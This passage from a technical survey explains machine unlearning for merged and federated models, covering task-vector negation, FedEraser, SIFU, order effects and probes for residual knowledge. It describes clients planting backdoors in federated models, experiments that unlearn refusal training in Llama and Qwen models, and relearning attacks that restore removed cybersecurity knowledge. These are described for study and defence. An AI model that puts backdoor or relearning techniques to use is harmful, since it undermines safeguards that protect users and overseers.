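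In the layer with two inputs, suppose A's vector is (3, 0) and B's is (3, 4), so the merged vector is (6, 4). Removing everything along A's direction, (1, 0), would leave (0, 4), and B's output for the input (0.6, 0.8) would be 3.2 instead of the correct 5. Here σ is 0.6, so the formula gives a forget component of (6/3.3, 0), or about (1.82, 0). With α = 1.65, the subtraction leaves exactly B's vector, (3, 4). The operator could calculate this scale because each party's inputs lie along a single line. In a real layer, both parties' inputs spread over many of the same directions, so the operator has to find a scale by testing the edited model.

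In most of their experiments, Tang and colleagues ran 100 steps of an optimiser towards the minimum instead of using the exact formula. This made little difference with classifier-based directions. But with directions of greatest variation, the result depended on the number of steps, and the exact formula performed much worse for one model trained from scratch.

### Overlap from layer to layer

Tang and colleagues also measured how far the directions to forget lie within the main directions of the data to retain, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the average overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block. Early layers detect edges and textures that nearly all images share, while later layers respond to particular kinds of objects. Leaving the first 35 or 40 of the 53 convolutional layers unchanged preserved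 the forgetting and improved accuracy on the other images by 2 to 5 percentage points.

These measurements also require data from the remaining parties, whereas negation needs only the departing party's data. The parties may not have to share raw data, though. For the version that uses directions of greatest variation, each party could send the operator a statistical summary of its inputs to each layer, and the operator could add the summaries.

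### Comparison with retraining

The experiments in *Unmerge* started from one model trained on a whole dataset, not from a merger of separate models. Tang and colleagues then removed either five related classes from CIFAR-100, such as kinds of trees, or ten from TinyImageNet, such as breeds of dogs and cats. They retrained the reference model on the remaining classes only.

Their main score compares a model's accuracy with the reference's on the removed training images, the retained training images and a separate test set. It subtracts each difference from 1 and multiplies the three results, so a perfect match scores 1. On TinyImageNet, negation differed from the reference by 0.3, 10.3 and 11.9 percentage points, so its score is about 0.997 × 0.897 × 0.881 = 0.789.

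The table covers models that started from a pre-trained base. Accuracies are in percent, the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three groups of classes, and the last row shows the best of three versions of the method for each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-100, removed images | CIFAR-100, test set | CIFAR-100, score | TinyImageNet, removed images | TinyImageNet, test set | TinyImageNet, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
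| Retraining | 0.0 | 80.5 | 1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 1 |
| Negation | 2.3 | 72.8 | 0.858 | 0.3 | 62.6 | 0.789 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 73.5 | 0.860 | 0.9 | 64.3 | 0.816 |
| Unmerge | 0.1 | 79.3 | 0.985 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 0.990 |

Negation removed the classes but lowered test accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 12 on TinyImageNet. Tang and colleagues attribute this drop to overlap between the negated vector and directions that the remaining classes use. Their method lost much of its advantage when they removed the second term of its objective, which protects those directions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NegMerge, which had only three fine-tuning runs to combine instead of 10 to 30.

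The operator needs the right base model. When Tang and colleagues computed the merged task vector from a different pre-trained ResNet-50, the scores of the three versions fell from 0.94–0.99 to 0.06–0.47. Using zeros in place of the base weights worked much better, with scores of 0.94–0.96 after they adjusted α.

They also chose their settings by comparing the results with the retrained model, which an operator would not have. As a substitute, they tried the smallest α that reduced accuracy on the removed images to 1% or less. This gave the best available score in five of six tests on the tree classes, and a score 0.003 lower in the sixth. The rule works because a model that has never seen a class cannot name it. In a merger where other parties have the same skill as A, the correct accuracy after removal is not zero, and the operator would have to estimate it another way.

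High scores are also weaker evidence of removal than they appear. Tang and colleagues report that blocking the removed classes in the unedited model's output matches retraining on this score, even though the weights don't change. A linear classifier trained on internal activations also recovered the removed classes from every approximately edited model they tested, including their own. They therefore claim only that their method brings the model's outputs and the distribution of its activations closer to those of the retrained model.

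Tang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a language model using the TOFU questions about invented authors. They removed 20 authors from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on all 200. The average probability of the correct answers about those 20 fell from 0.951 to 0.200, compared with 0.124 for the retrained model. In a standard statistical test, the two models' answers about the removed authors no longer differed significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.13). General performance was 0.630, compared with 0.650 after retraining. RMU, the best of three existing methods they ran, reached p = 0.09 and a general performance of 0.633. However, they ran RMU with default settings, while they had tuned their own method using the retrained model.

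The language experiment looks less like subtracting a contribution than the image experiments do. The two sets of inputs overlapped almost completely, at 0.87 to 0.91, so the method worked only after Tang and colleagues excluded the 1,024 main directions of the data to retain. The remaining directions contained little of the merged task vector, and the best scale was 64, compared with at most 2.5 for the image models. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this edit pushes the model far along directions specific to the removed authors instead of taking out what training had added.

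### Data that resemble the other parties' data

The method fails when the data to forget have nothing in common that sets them apart. Tang and colleagues selected 2,500 training images at random from all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Models retrained without these images still classified 75% of them correctly when trained from scratch, and 85% when trained from a pre-trained base. In the models trained from scratch, both versions of *Unmerge* they tested left accuracy on these images at 97% or higher. Stronger subtraction lowered accuracy on both the removed and the retained images. The pre-trained model could match its retrained counterpart's accuracy on the removed images only by losing 13 percentage points on the retained ones.

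Two older methods scored better because they trained the model to give random labels to the removed images, but this made those images easier to identify. Membership inference attacks, which try to use a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data, were right about the removed images 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% after retraining.

Kim and colleagues report a better result for NegMerge when removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The resulting model classified 96.6% of the removed images correctly, compared with 94.8% for the retrained model, and the two models scored nearly the same under a membership inference attack. Removing images from CIFAR-10 is an easier test, though, because the dataset has only ten classes and retraining itself barely lowers accuracy on the removed images.

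Another experiment by Tang and colleagues is closer to the case of two parties with similar data. They removed half of the training images of each tree class and kept the other half. The retrained models were at least 99.9% accurate on the kept half and 71% or 74% accurate on the removed half. Their method lowered accuracy on the removed half to between 67% and 74%, but it also lowered accuracy on the kept half to almost the same level. On new pictures of trees, the edited models scored 18 to 26 points below the retrained ones.

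If the two halves had belonged to different parties, A's departure would have badly damaged B's model. The overall scores were still between 0.90 and 0.97 because B's half made up only 2.6% of the retained images. An operator should therefore test each remaining party's inputs separately.

Tang and colleagues propose a separability score that the operator can calculate before changing any weights. It multiplies the share of variation that Q_F captures in the data to forget by 1 minus the average overlap. The score was 0.17 for whole tree classes and 0.07 for random images, so the operator can use it to identify the random case in advance. It was also 0.17 for half of each tree class, so a high score does not mean that A's data can be separated from B's.

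### Comparing the weights with a retrained model

Tang and colleagues also tested whether their method recovers the retrained model's task vector. They measured relative error, which is the length of the difference between two task vectors divided by the length of the reference vector, averaged over the layers. Identical models have an error of 0, and the base model, whose task vector is zero, has an error of 1.

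For models with a pre-trained base, the error between independent retrainings without the tree classes was 0.72 to 0.73, even though only the order of the data differed. The unedited model, which had learned the tree classes, had an error of 0.75 relative to the retrained reference, and this was still 0.75 after editing with the three versions of *Unmerge*. The edits changed the model's behaviour without bringing its weights measurably closer to the reference.

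The tree images may have affected the weights more than the small gap between 0.73 and 0.75 suggests. If their effect is at right angles to the random differences between runs, the squares of the two lengths add up, so an effect about 0.2 times as long as the reference vector would raise the error by only 0.025, from 0.725 to 0.75.

The comparison is useless if retraining starts from scratch. Independent retrainings from scratch had errors of 1.54 to 1.67 and a cosine similarity of about 0.005, so their weights had almost nothing in common. Even when they started from the pre-trained base, the cosine similarity was only 0.68 to 0.69, not much higher than the 0.6 between (3, −1) and (1, −3), the two versions of A's model in the two-weight network.

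When training is random, "the same weights" therefore cannot mean weights close to those of a single retrained model. A strict closeness test would reject a second, equally valid retraining, and a test loose enough to accept it would be nearly loose enough to accept the unedited model. The formal (ε, δ) standard avoids this problem, but checking it by experiment would require many retrainings.

Comparing outputs gives more information, but good accuracy can still be misleading. One version of *Unmerge* came within 0.12 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on the removed tree images. Yet its predicted probabilities for those images were further from the retrained model's than those of any other edited model Tang and colleagues compared in this test.

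The strict standard is still useful when the remaining parties have their task vectors and the merging rule is deterministic, because the operator can then build the merged model without A and compare every weight. An operator who has to estimate A's contribution because those task vectors are missing usually cannot make this comparison.

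## When the parties went on training together

After joint training, an operator cannot rely on subtracting a party's task vector to remove its contribution, even if the operator has kept every party's vector. Each party computed its updates on weights that the others had already changed, so if one party had never joined, the others' later updates would have been different too.

### Why a complete log is not enough

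Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. A's data pull it towards 4, B's data pull it towards 1, and each training step covers half the remaining distance. A trains first and moves the weight to 2, then B moves it to 1.5. The log contains updates of +2 from A and −0.5 from B. Subtracting A's update from 1.5 leaves −0.5, but B alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 0.5.

The log is accurate, but B lowered the weight only because A had pushed it past 1. Without A, B's update would have been +0.5. B's step halved the effect of A's step, from 2 to 1, so the operator should have subtracted 1.

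Longer training makes the error worse. If A and B keep taking turns, the weight soon returns to about 2 at the end of every round, because A pushes it up by 1 and B pulls it back down by 1. But A's logged updates keep adding up, and after ten rounds they total about 11.3. Subtracting that total from the weight leaves about −9.3, while B alone would have reached almost exactly 1.

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Split Federated Unlearning*, prove a general version of this. Let δ be the difference between the model after T rounds and the model that the same training would have produced without the departing party. Then

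δ = Σₜ (J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{t+1}) bₜ

Here bₜ is the change that the party's presence made directly in round t, and each matrix J describes how a later round enlarges, shrinks or rotates an existing difference. In the example, b is 2 for A's step and J is ½ for B's step, so δ is 1.

An operator can log what A sent, but the matrices also depend on the other parties' data, and each has d² entries for a model with d weights. In a neural network, they also depend on the path training would have taken without A, which is what the operator is trying to find. The example avoids this problem only because B's step halves every difference, whatever the weight.

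### Federated learning as repeated merging

The closest case that researchers have tested is a client leaving federated learning, a method in which many clients train one model without pooling their data. A typical round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains it for a while on its own data.
3. Each client sends back the resulting change in the weights.
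4. The server averages these changes, usually giving more influence to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model.

Each round is a small weight merger with the current model as its base. After one round, the server can still remove a client exactly by averaging only the other clients' updates. From the second round on, the base already contains the departing client's influence.

The table shows two federated rounds for the one-weight model. A and B now start each round from the same weight, and the server averages their updates.

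| Round | A's update | B's update | Joint model after the round | B alone after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +1.375 | −0.125 | 1.875 | 0.75 |

The retrained reference is 0.75. Adding up only B's stored updates gives 0.375, because A's influence reversed the direction of B's second update.

Federated clients usually learn the same task, and in the experiments below one research group simulates all of them. So the results are only indirect evidence about models that serve principals with different aims.

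### Recalibrating stored updates

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced a method called FedEraser, which corrects the direction of the stored updates. During training, the server stores the clients' updates at regular intervals, for example every second round. When a client leaves, the server starts again from the initial model. It can reuse the remaining clients' first updates unchanged, because the departing client had not yet influenced the model they started from. For each later stored round, the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model. If U is a client's stored update and V its new one, the server uses

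|U| · V / |V|

which has the length of the old update and the direction of the new one. The server then averages these corrected updates and moves on to the next stored round.

In the example, the first round takes the weight to 0.5. B then trains briefly from there and the weight increases, so the server changes B's stored update from −0.125 to +0.125. The result is 0.625, which is closer to 0.75 than the 0.375 from the uncorrected updates. It is not exact because the size of B's stored update also depended on A.

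Liu and colleagues tested FedEraser with 20 clients and small networks. Storing every second round's updates and halving the clients' training should make it four times as fast as retraining, and in the tests it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast. Its test accuracy differed from the retrained models' by an average of 0.61 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 40.8% when the server replayed the stored updates without correcting them. For a model trained on census data, the average angle between the last layer's weights and the retrained model's was 4.0°, compared with 10.6° without the correction.

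Storing fewer rounds saves time but may leave more of the departed client's influence in the model. On shopping data, lengthening the interval between stored rounds from one to ten raised accuracy on that client's data from 81.3% to 93.7%, which Liu and colleagues suggest could be a sign of remaining influence. However, accuracy on unrelated test data rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model may just have improved overall. FedEraser has no formal guarantee that the client's influence is gone.

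### Subtraction followed by distillation

In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues subtract the departing client's updates anyway and then repair the damage to the model. The server needs only a running total of each client's updates, not a record of every round. It divides the departing client's total by the number of clients and subtracts the result from the final model. In the one-weight example, this gives 1.875 − 3.375/2, or about 0.19.

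The repair uses distillation on unlabelled data held by the server, with the original model as the teacher and the damaged model as the student. No client has to take part. The table gives test accuracy in percent for four of the eight combinations of dataset and network, each with ten clients.

| Dataset and network | Original | After subtraction | After distillation | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
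| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.1 | 32.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 99.7 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Yelp reviews, DistilBERT | 61.4 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| IMDB film reviews, DistilBERT | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 92.4 |

Subtraction harmed DistilBERT much less. DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model that the clients fine-tuned. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so each client's updates may have had less effect on the other clients' updates.

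Wu and colleagues tested whether the departing client's influence was gone by having that client plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a wrong answer whenever a chosen pattern appears in the input. For the VGG16 network, the backdoor worked 96.2% of the time before removal, never after subtraction, and 2.2% of the time after distillation. The retrained model made the same error 3.8% of the time.

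A backdoor is a favourable test for this method. The teacher still contains everything the departed client taught it, but the backdoor doesn't affect its outputs unless the distillation data contain the pattern. If a hospital had instead taught the model to recognise a disease, that skill would show in the teacher's outputs on ordinary scans, and the student could learn it again. In one comparison, a VGG16 network with random starting weights reached 78.6% accuracy by learning from the same teacher, so much of the repaired model's accuracy may have come from the teacher rather than from what was left after subtraction.

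Distillation can also remove contributions from clients who stay. In another experiment, four clients each planted a backdoor with its own pattern and wrong answer. Subtracting one client's updates left the other three backdoors intact, but the distillation that followed largely disabled them. This is welcome when the clients are attackers, but if they were honest parties whose contributions mattered only for rare inputs, distillation might erase those contributions too.

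When the four attackers worked together, each teaching the model one piece of a larger pattern, the complete pattern still worked after the server removed one of them. The server had to remove at least two to disable it.

A survey also titled *Federated Unlearning* (2024) points out that the server must be able to tell which client sent each update. This conflicts with protocols that protect clients' privacy by letting the server see only the sum of the updates.

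### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

In *SIFU* (Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues, 2024), the server returns to an earlier version of the model, on which the departing client had little influence, rather than trying to correct the final one. It then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining influence and continues training without that client.

The server has to limit the client's influence without knowing the retrained reference. In each round s, it calculates Δₛ, the distance between the average update with the client and the average without it. After n rounds, the joint model can differ from the reference by at most

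Ψ(n) = Σₛ B^((n − s − 1)K) · Δₛ

The sum covers rounds 0 to n − 1. K is the number of training steps a client takes per round, and B limits how much a single step can enlarge a difference between two models. The sum has the same structure as the formula from Chen and colleagues, but one number replaces each matrix, so the server can calculate an upper limit without knowing the true difference. In the one-weight example, Δ is 0.75 in both rounds, K is 1 and B is ½. The limit is 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125, which in this simple case equals the true difference, 1.875 − 0.75.

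For the (ε, δ) standard, where δ is now the small probability from the definition of unlearning, the noise added to every weight must have a standard deviation of

σ = Ψ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise is about 9.7 times the limit Ψ. Noise of that size could ruin a finished model, so the server decides how much noise is acceptable and then finds the latest version for which Ψ is small enough. If a client had a large influence from the beginning, the server has to go back almost to the start, and removal takes nearly as much work as retraining.

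The server can choose these versions during training. Once a client's Ψ exceeds the limit, no later version is suitable for removing that client, so the server keeps one checkpoint per client and discards the rest. The method also handles several departures in a row.

Fraboni and colleagues ran tests with 100 clients, 30 of whom left in three groups of ten. After each departure, training continued until accuracy on the remaining clients' data recovered. For the neural networks, their method gave the best combination of speed and forgetting, while FedEraser needed more rounds than retraining from scratch. Adding noise to the final model without first returning to an earlier version failed on harder data such as CIFAR-10, because the model could not recover.

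The formal guarantee is weaker in these experiments than in the theory because Fraboni and colleagues set B to 1 throughout, a choice they justify by experiment. B is above 1 when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks, so setting it to 1 makes Ψ, and therefore the noise, smaller than the theorem requires.

### Federated unlearning in 2026

FedEraser did much worse in recent comparisons than in the original tests. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, simulated 64 clients, with 16 taking part in each round, and removed one whose training labels had been tampered with. They compared retraining with seven earlier methods and with their own, PDF.

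PDF records the typical direction of each client's updates to the last layer. When a client leaves, the server selects 25 of the remaining clients and runs 20 more rounds with only those. It gives priority to clients whose updates agreed with the overall direction of training but differed from the departing client's, because clients with similar updates to the departing one's might teach the model the same things again. Updates from periods when the model was learning especially fast count for more.

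The table shows percent accuracy on the remaining clients' data. In the uneven case, clients hold very different mixtures of image classes. PDF has a setting that trades forgetting against accuracy, and the table uses the value that favours accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uneven | CIFAR-10, more even | CIFAR-100, uneven | CIFAR-100, more even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 55.3 | 86.9 | 55.2 | 58.9 |
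| FedEraser | 9.7 | 24.7 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Best of the seven earlier methods | 52.1 | 83.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| PDF | 57.1 | 84.1 | 49.1 | 54.2 |

Guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy, so FedEraser had left the model no better than chance in the uneven CIFAR-10 case. The networks were larger than in the original tests, and only a quarter of the clients took part in each round. Nguyen and Pham were also testing FedEraser as a competitor to their own method, but Fraboni and colleagues found it slow to recover too.

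Nguyen and Pham rank a method higher the less often the resulting model predicts the departed client's tampered labels. In the uneven CIFAR-10 case, PDF's balanced setting scored 0%, while the retrained model scored 6.9%. If the goal is to match the retrained model, 0% is almost seven points too low.

Methods also differ greatly in what the server must store and who has to help. The next table is for 64 clients, with 16 taking part in each of 100 rounds and FedEraser storing every second round. It counts records as large as the whole model.

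| Method | What the server stores | Model-sized records | Who trains during removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing extra | 0 | Remaining clients |
| FedEraser | Individual updates | 800 | Remaining clients |
| Subtraction and distillation | One total per client | 64 | Server |
| SIFU | One checkpoint per client and a measure of influence | Up to 64 | Remaining clients |
| PDF | Last-layer direction and two numbers per client | Far less than 1 in these tests | 25 remaining clients |
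| FedQUIT | Nothing extra | 0 | Departing client |

*FedQUIT* (2024) builds an artificial teacher from the current model and has the departing client distil from it on its own data in a single round. This is convenient when the client cooperates, but not when it has already disappeared or been expelled for an attack. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, describes ways for the other approaches to use fewer resources, such as sending updates with fewer digits, dropping many of their entries or restricting them to low rank.

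All these figures are for models that are small by current standards. For a model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format, 800 records would take up about 11 TB.

### Why the order of training matters

The least demanding methods need neither stored updates nor the remaining parties' data. Yu and colleagues call an unlearning method local if it uses only gradients computed on the data to forget. They prove that a local method that ignores the order in which the model learned its data cannot always achieve retrain equivalence, meaning that the model behaves like one retrained without the data to forget.

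The one-weight model shows why. When A trains before B, the weight ends at 1.5. When B trains first, B moves it from 0 to 0.5 and A then moves it to 2.25. The reference without A is 0.5 in both cases. Suppose the operator uses gradient ascent on A's data, with a step size that doubles the weight's distance from A's target of 4. The weight at 2.25 moves to 0.5, the reference value, because this step reverses A's last one. The weight at 1.5 moves to −1. The gap between the two models has grown from 0.75 to 1.5, and every further step doubles it.

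The theorem extends this to linear models with many weights, under the following assumptions:

- Training has two stages, on datasets A and B. Each stage minimises the squared prediction error plus μ times the squared distance from the previous stage's weights. With μ = 1 and one example per party, this gives the half-steps of the one-weight model.
- The data come from continuous probability distributions, so exact coincidences have probability zero.
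- None of the k inputs to forget is a combination of the others, and there are at least k test inputs.
- Unlearning is gradient ascent with a fixed step size η.

The proof compares the model trained on A and then B with the model trained in the opposite order. Both unlearn the same examples, so the examples' target values cancel out when one model is subtracted from the other. If D₀ is the initial difference in weights and X contains the inputs to forget, the difference after t steps is

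Dₜ = (I + M)ᵗ D₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

The part of D₀ that lies along the inputs to forget grows with every step, while the part at right angles to them stays the same. Yu and colleagues show that the growing part, p, is almost never zero. After enough steps, the average squared distance d between the two models' predictions on m test inputs therefore satisfies

d ≥ (s²‖p‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

Here s is a positive number that measures how strongly the growing part affects the test predictions, and ρ is a positive growth rate. If ρ is 0.1, the lower bound becomes about 6.7 times as large every ten steps.

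If both models are within ε of the same reference, they are at most 4ε apart, because d is a squared distance. Once the bound exceeds 4ε, at most one of them can meet the standard. The theorem doesn't rule out success for one particular order, as the weight that moved to 0.5 shows. It also doesn't show what happens in the first few steps, which matter most in practice because long gradient ascent ruins a model.

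### Unlearning in language models trained in stages

To see whether the early steps also depend on order, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with low-rank adapters in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and kept the other three in the same order. The reference model trained without the refusal data is therefore the same for all four versions, apart from randomness in training.

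They then used three local methods, gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, to make each version unlearn the refusals. All three make the unwanted answers less likely, but NPO and SimNPO push less hard once those answers have become unlikely. The table shows how much the average log probability of 21 refusal phrases fell under gradient ascent, so higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
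|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last, and in the largest Qwen model the refusals became more likely. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their scores show two, both with SimNPO.

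The one-weight model suggests a partial explanation. A model that has just trained on some data fits them well, so the gradient is small and the first unlearning steps are short. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some versions of the smaller Llama models started with almost identical predictions and still diverged.

A party that leaves straight after its own training stage may be the hardest to remove with a local method but the easiest to remove by restoring the checkpoint from before that stage.

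The order also changed how unlearning affected other skills. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.9 percentage points when the refusals came first and lowered it by 22.5 points when they came third. In Llama 2 13B, accuracy rose in every version, by between 12 and 36 points. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds only for small models, so chance may account for some of the spread in the large ones. They also didn't measure which version came closest to a retrained model, because a large enough divergence between versions already shows that they can't all match it.

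A smaller experiment tested whether forgetting one answer also suppresses a paraphrase of it. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers, using all six possible orders of the three responses. They then made the model unlearn one compliant answer. The other became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the unlearned answer had come first.

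Yu and colleagues describe forgetting only one wording as superficial and often undesirable, which makes sense for unsafe answers. In a merger, however, forgetting only one could be the right result. If A supplied one wording and B the other, a reference model retrained without A would still contain B's wording, and forgetting both would damage B's contribution.

### Methods that the theorem does not cover

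The proof applies to gradient ascent in linear models, and the language model experiments only suggest that similar limits hold more widely. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the retained data, prepare for removal during training, or offer certified guarantees based on stronger access to the model or data. FedEraser uses the remaining clients' data and a stored history, and SIFU prepares by saving checkpoints, so the theorem does not show that either would fail.

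Knowing the order can be enough in simple cases. An operator who knows that A trained first and that B's step halves every difference can subtract 1 from 1.5 to get the correct 0.5. In a neural network, the equivalent calculation needs the matrices J. Retained data can replace that knowledge, but Yu and colleagues note that the amount needed typically grows with the data's complexity.

The parties can avoid the problem by never training on one another's changes, as in SIFT-Masks. But they may then miss abilities that only joint training produces, as happened with Zhou and Rodolà's separately trained adapters.

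## What remains after removal

Residue is any difference caused by the departed party, A, between the edited model and a reference model retrained without A. An operator who finds traces of A in the edited model therefore has to check whether a model that never included A would show them too. The table lists the main kinds of residue, with a test and a control for each.

| Residue | Test | Control |
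|---|---|---|
| Information in the model's activations | Train a small decoder to extract it | The same kind of decoder, trained on the retrained reference |
| Knowledge that returns quickly | Fine-tune briefly on some of the removed data | The reference, with the same data and budget |
| Knowledge that returns after rounding | Repeat the tests in low precision | The reference, rounded in the same way |
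| Behaviour that persists | Rephrase questions and sample many answers | The reference's answers to the same questions |
| Damage to the parties who stay | Measure accuracy on each party's inputs | The reference's accuracy on the same inputs |
| Other parties' contributions in the departing party's model | Any of the tests above | A model that the departing party trained alone |

Most of the evidence comes from approximate removal methods applied to language models that one research group had fine-tuned on all the data at once. Few of the experiments involve merged weights.

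### Information in the activations

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. The last layer converts these numbers into a score for every possible next word. A removal method can change this last step so that the model no longer gives a particular answer, although the hidden state still contains it.

For example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the model can output only two words. The score is h₁ + h₂ for one word and −h₁ + h₂ for the other. Only the difference between the scores, 2h₁, affects the words' probabilities, so h₂ has no effect on the output. If h₂ is 1 for patients with a certain disease and 0 for everyone else, the output does not reveal the diagnosis, but anyone who can inspect the hidden state can read it from h₂.

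Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of this. Let S be the sensitive information, R the hidden state, Z the next word and C the preceding text. Suppose that moving the hidden state one unit in a certain direction changes the words' scores by at most ε, apart from a constant added to all of them. Then

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log₂(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

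Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. μ is the average position along the direction for each value of S, and τ² is the variance of the noise around it. N(μ) measures the spread of μ and equals its variance if μ is normally distributed. In that case, if the variance of μ is three times τ², the hidden state contains at least 1 bit about S, even when ε is zero and the output contains none.

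The theorem shows that such a gap can exist, but not that removal methods produce one. To measure the gap, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of several edited models, using 80% of the removed questions, and tested the decoders on the rest. One question was about the year a television presenter hosted a party. A Llama 2 model edited with NPO output 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. On the TOFU questions about invented authors, almost all the methods left more information in the hidden states than appeared in the outputs.

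These experiments compare the decoders with the original model and with each edited model's own output. This comparison may overstate how much information remains, because a decoder trained on most of the questions about an author might learn to guess the answers to the rest. Running the same test on a retrained model would show how often this happens.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, do include a retrained model. They measure how well a model's activations reveal whether a text belonged to the removed data, which is a yes-or-no fact worth at most 1 bit. Their method divides the information in the original and edited models' activations into four parts: what only the original reveals, what only the edited model reveals, what both reveal, and what one can learn only by combining them. They call the part that both reveal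 residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train one simple classifier on each model, require the two to make the same predictions, and calculate

residual knowledge = H(Y) − ½ (loss on the original + loss on the edited model)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about membership before anyone looks at the activations.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, which pushes activations for the removed data towards a random direction. The retrained model had 0.002 bits, so the subject matter of the texts alone does not explain the other scores. In a Gemma model, NPO and one of its variants left 0.23 and 0.13 bits, although they scored the same on a standard measure of how closely the outputs match a retrained model's. Residual knowledge also predicted how easily further fine-tuning would reverse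 the removal (correlations of 0.60 to 0.71) better than a membership inference attack did (0.39 to 0.51).

The estimate is a lower bound, so a high score is good evidence that removal failed, but removal may also have failed when the score is low. RMU, for example, does well when the probe is a simple classifier, as in Goel and colleagues' audit, but Reisizadeh and colleagues found substantial leakage from it when their decoders generated free text.

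### Knowledge that returns with a little training

Any model can learn facts from new training data, so relearning is evidence of residue only if the edited model learns faster than a model that never saw A's data. Suppose brief fine-tuning raises accuracy on A's questions from 30% to 55% in the edited model and from 30% to 50% in the retrained reference. Only the 5-point difference between the gains is evidence of residue. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this control in a framework for testing models that process both images and text, training the edited and reference models on the same data with a matched budget.

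Results without the control can be hard to interpret. Reisizadeh and colleagues removed a set of news articles from a model and then fine-tuned it on a small part of the set. The original model scored 56.3 for reproducing the articles word for word. With NPO, the score fell to 0.3 after removal and rose to 41.5 after fine-tuning. With SimNPO, it fell to 13.9 and then rose to 78.9. Because 78.9 is well above the original score, the fine-tuning must have taught the model some of this text, and the scores alone do not show how much of it remained after removal.

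Testing on different facts from those used for fine-tuning partly solves this problem. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed a set of facts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. They split the facts so that knowing one group would help as little as possible with the other. The table gives percent accuracy on the cybersecurity test questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%.

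| Removal method | After removal | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of certain layers so that they no longer resemble the originals. CIR and MCU, Xiao and colleagues' method, both steer the editing away from the directions in which the activations vary most.

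They explain the difference as follows. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and nearly all texts use them. Ordinary removal methods mainly change the activations along these directions. When someone fine-tunes the model on a few of the removed facts, the training restores the shared directions, and the other facts return as well. Minor directions are more specific to individual texts, so training on one fact does little to restore another. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses after T steps is about

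1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In the measurements, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along dominant directions and much less along minor ones.

To check that the dominant directions were responsible, Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment but excluded the same number of middle-ranking or random directions. Accuracy after relearning was 36.9% when they excluded middle-ranking directions and 37.6% when they excluded random ones, compared with 31.6% for the dominant ones. However, MCU's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a rise from 20.2% to 25% need not involve any recovered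 knowledge.

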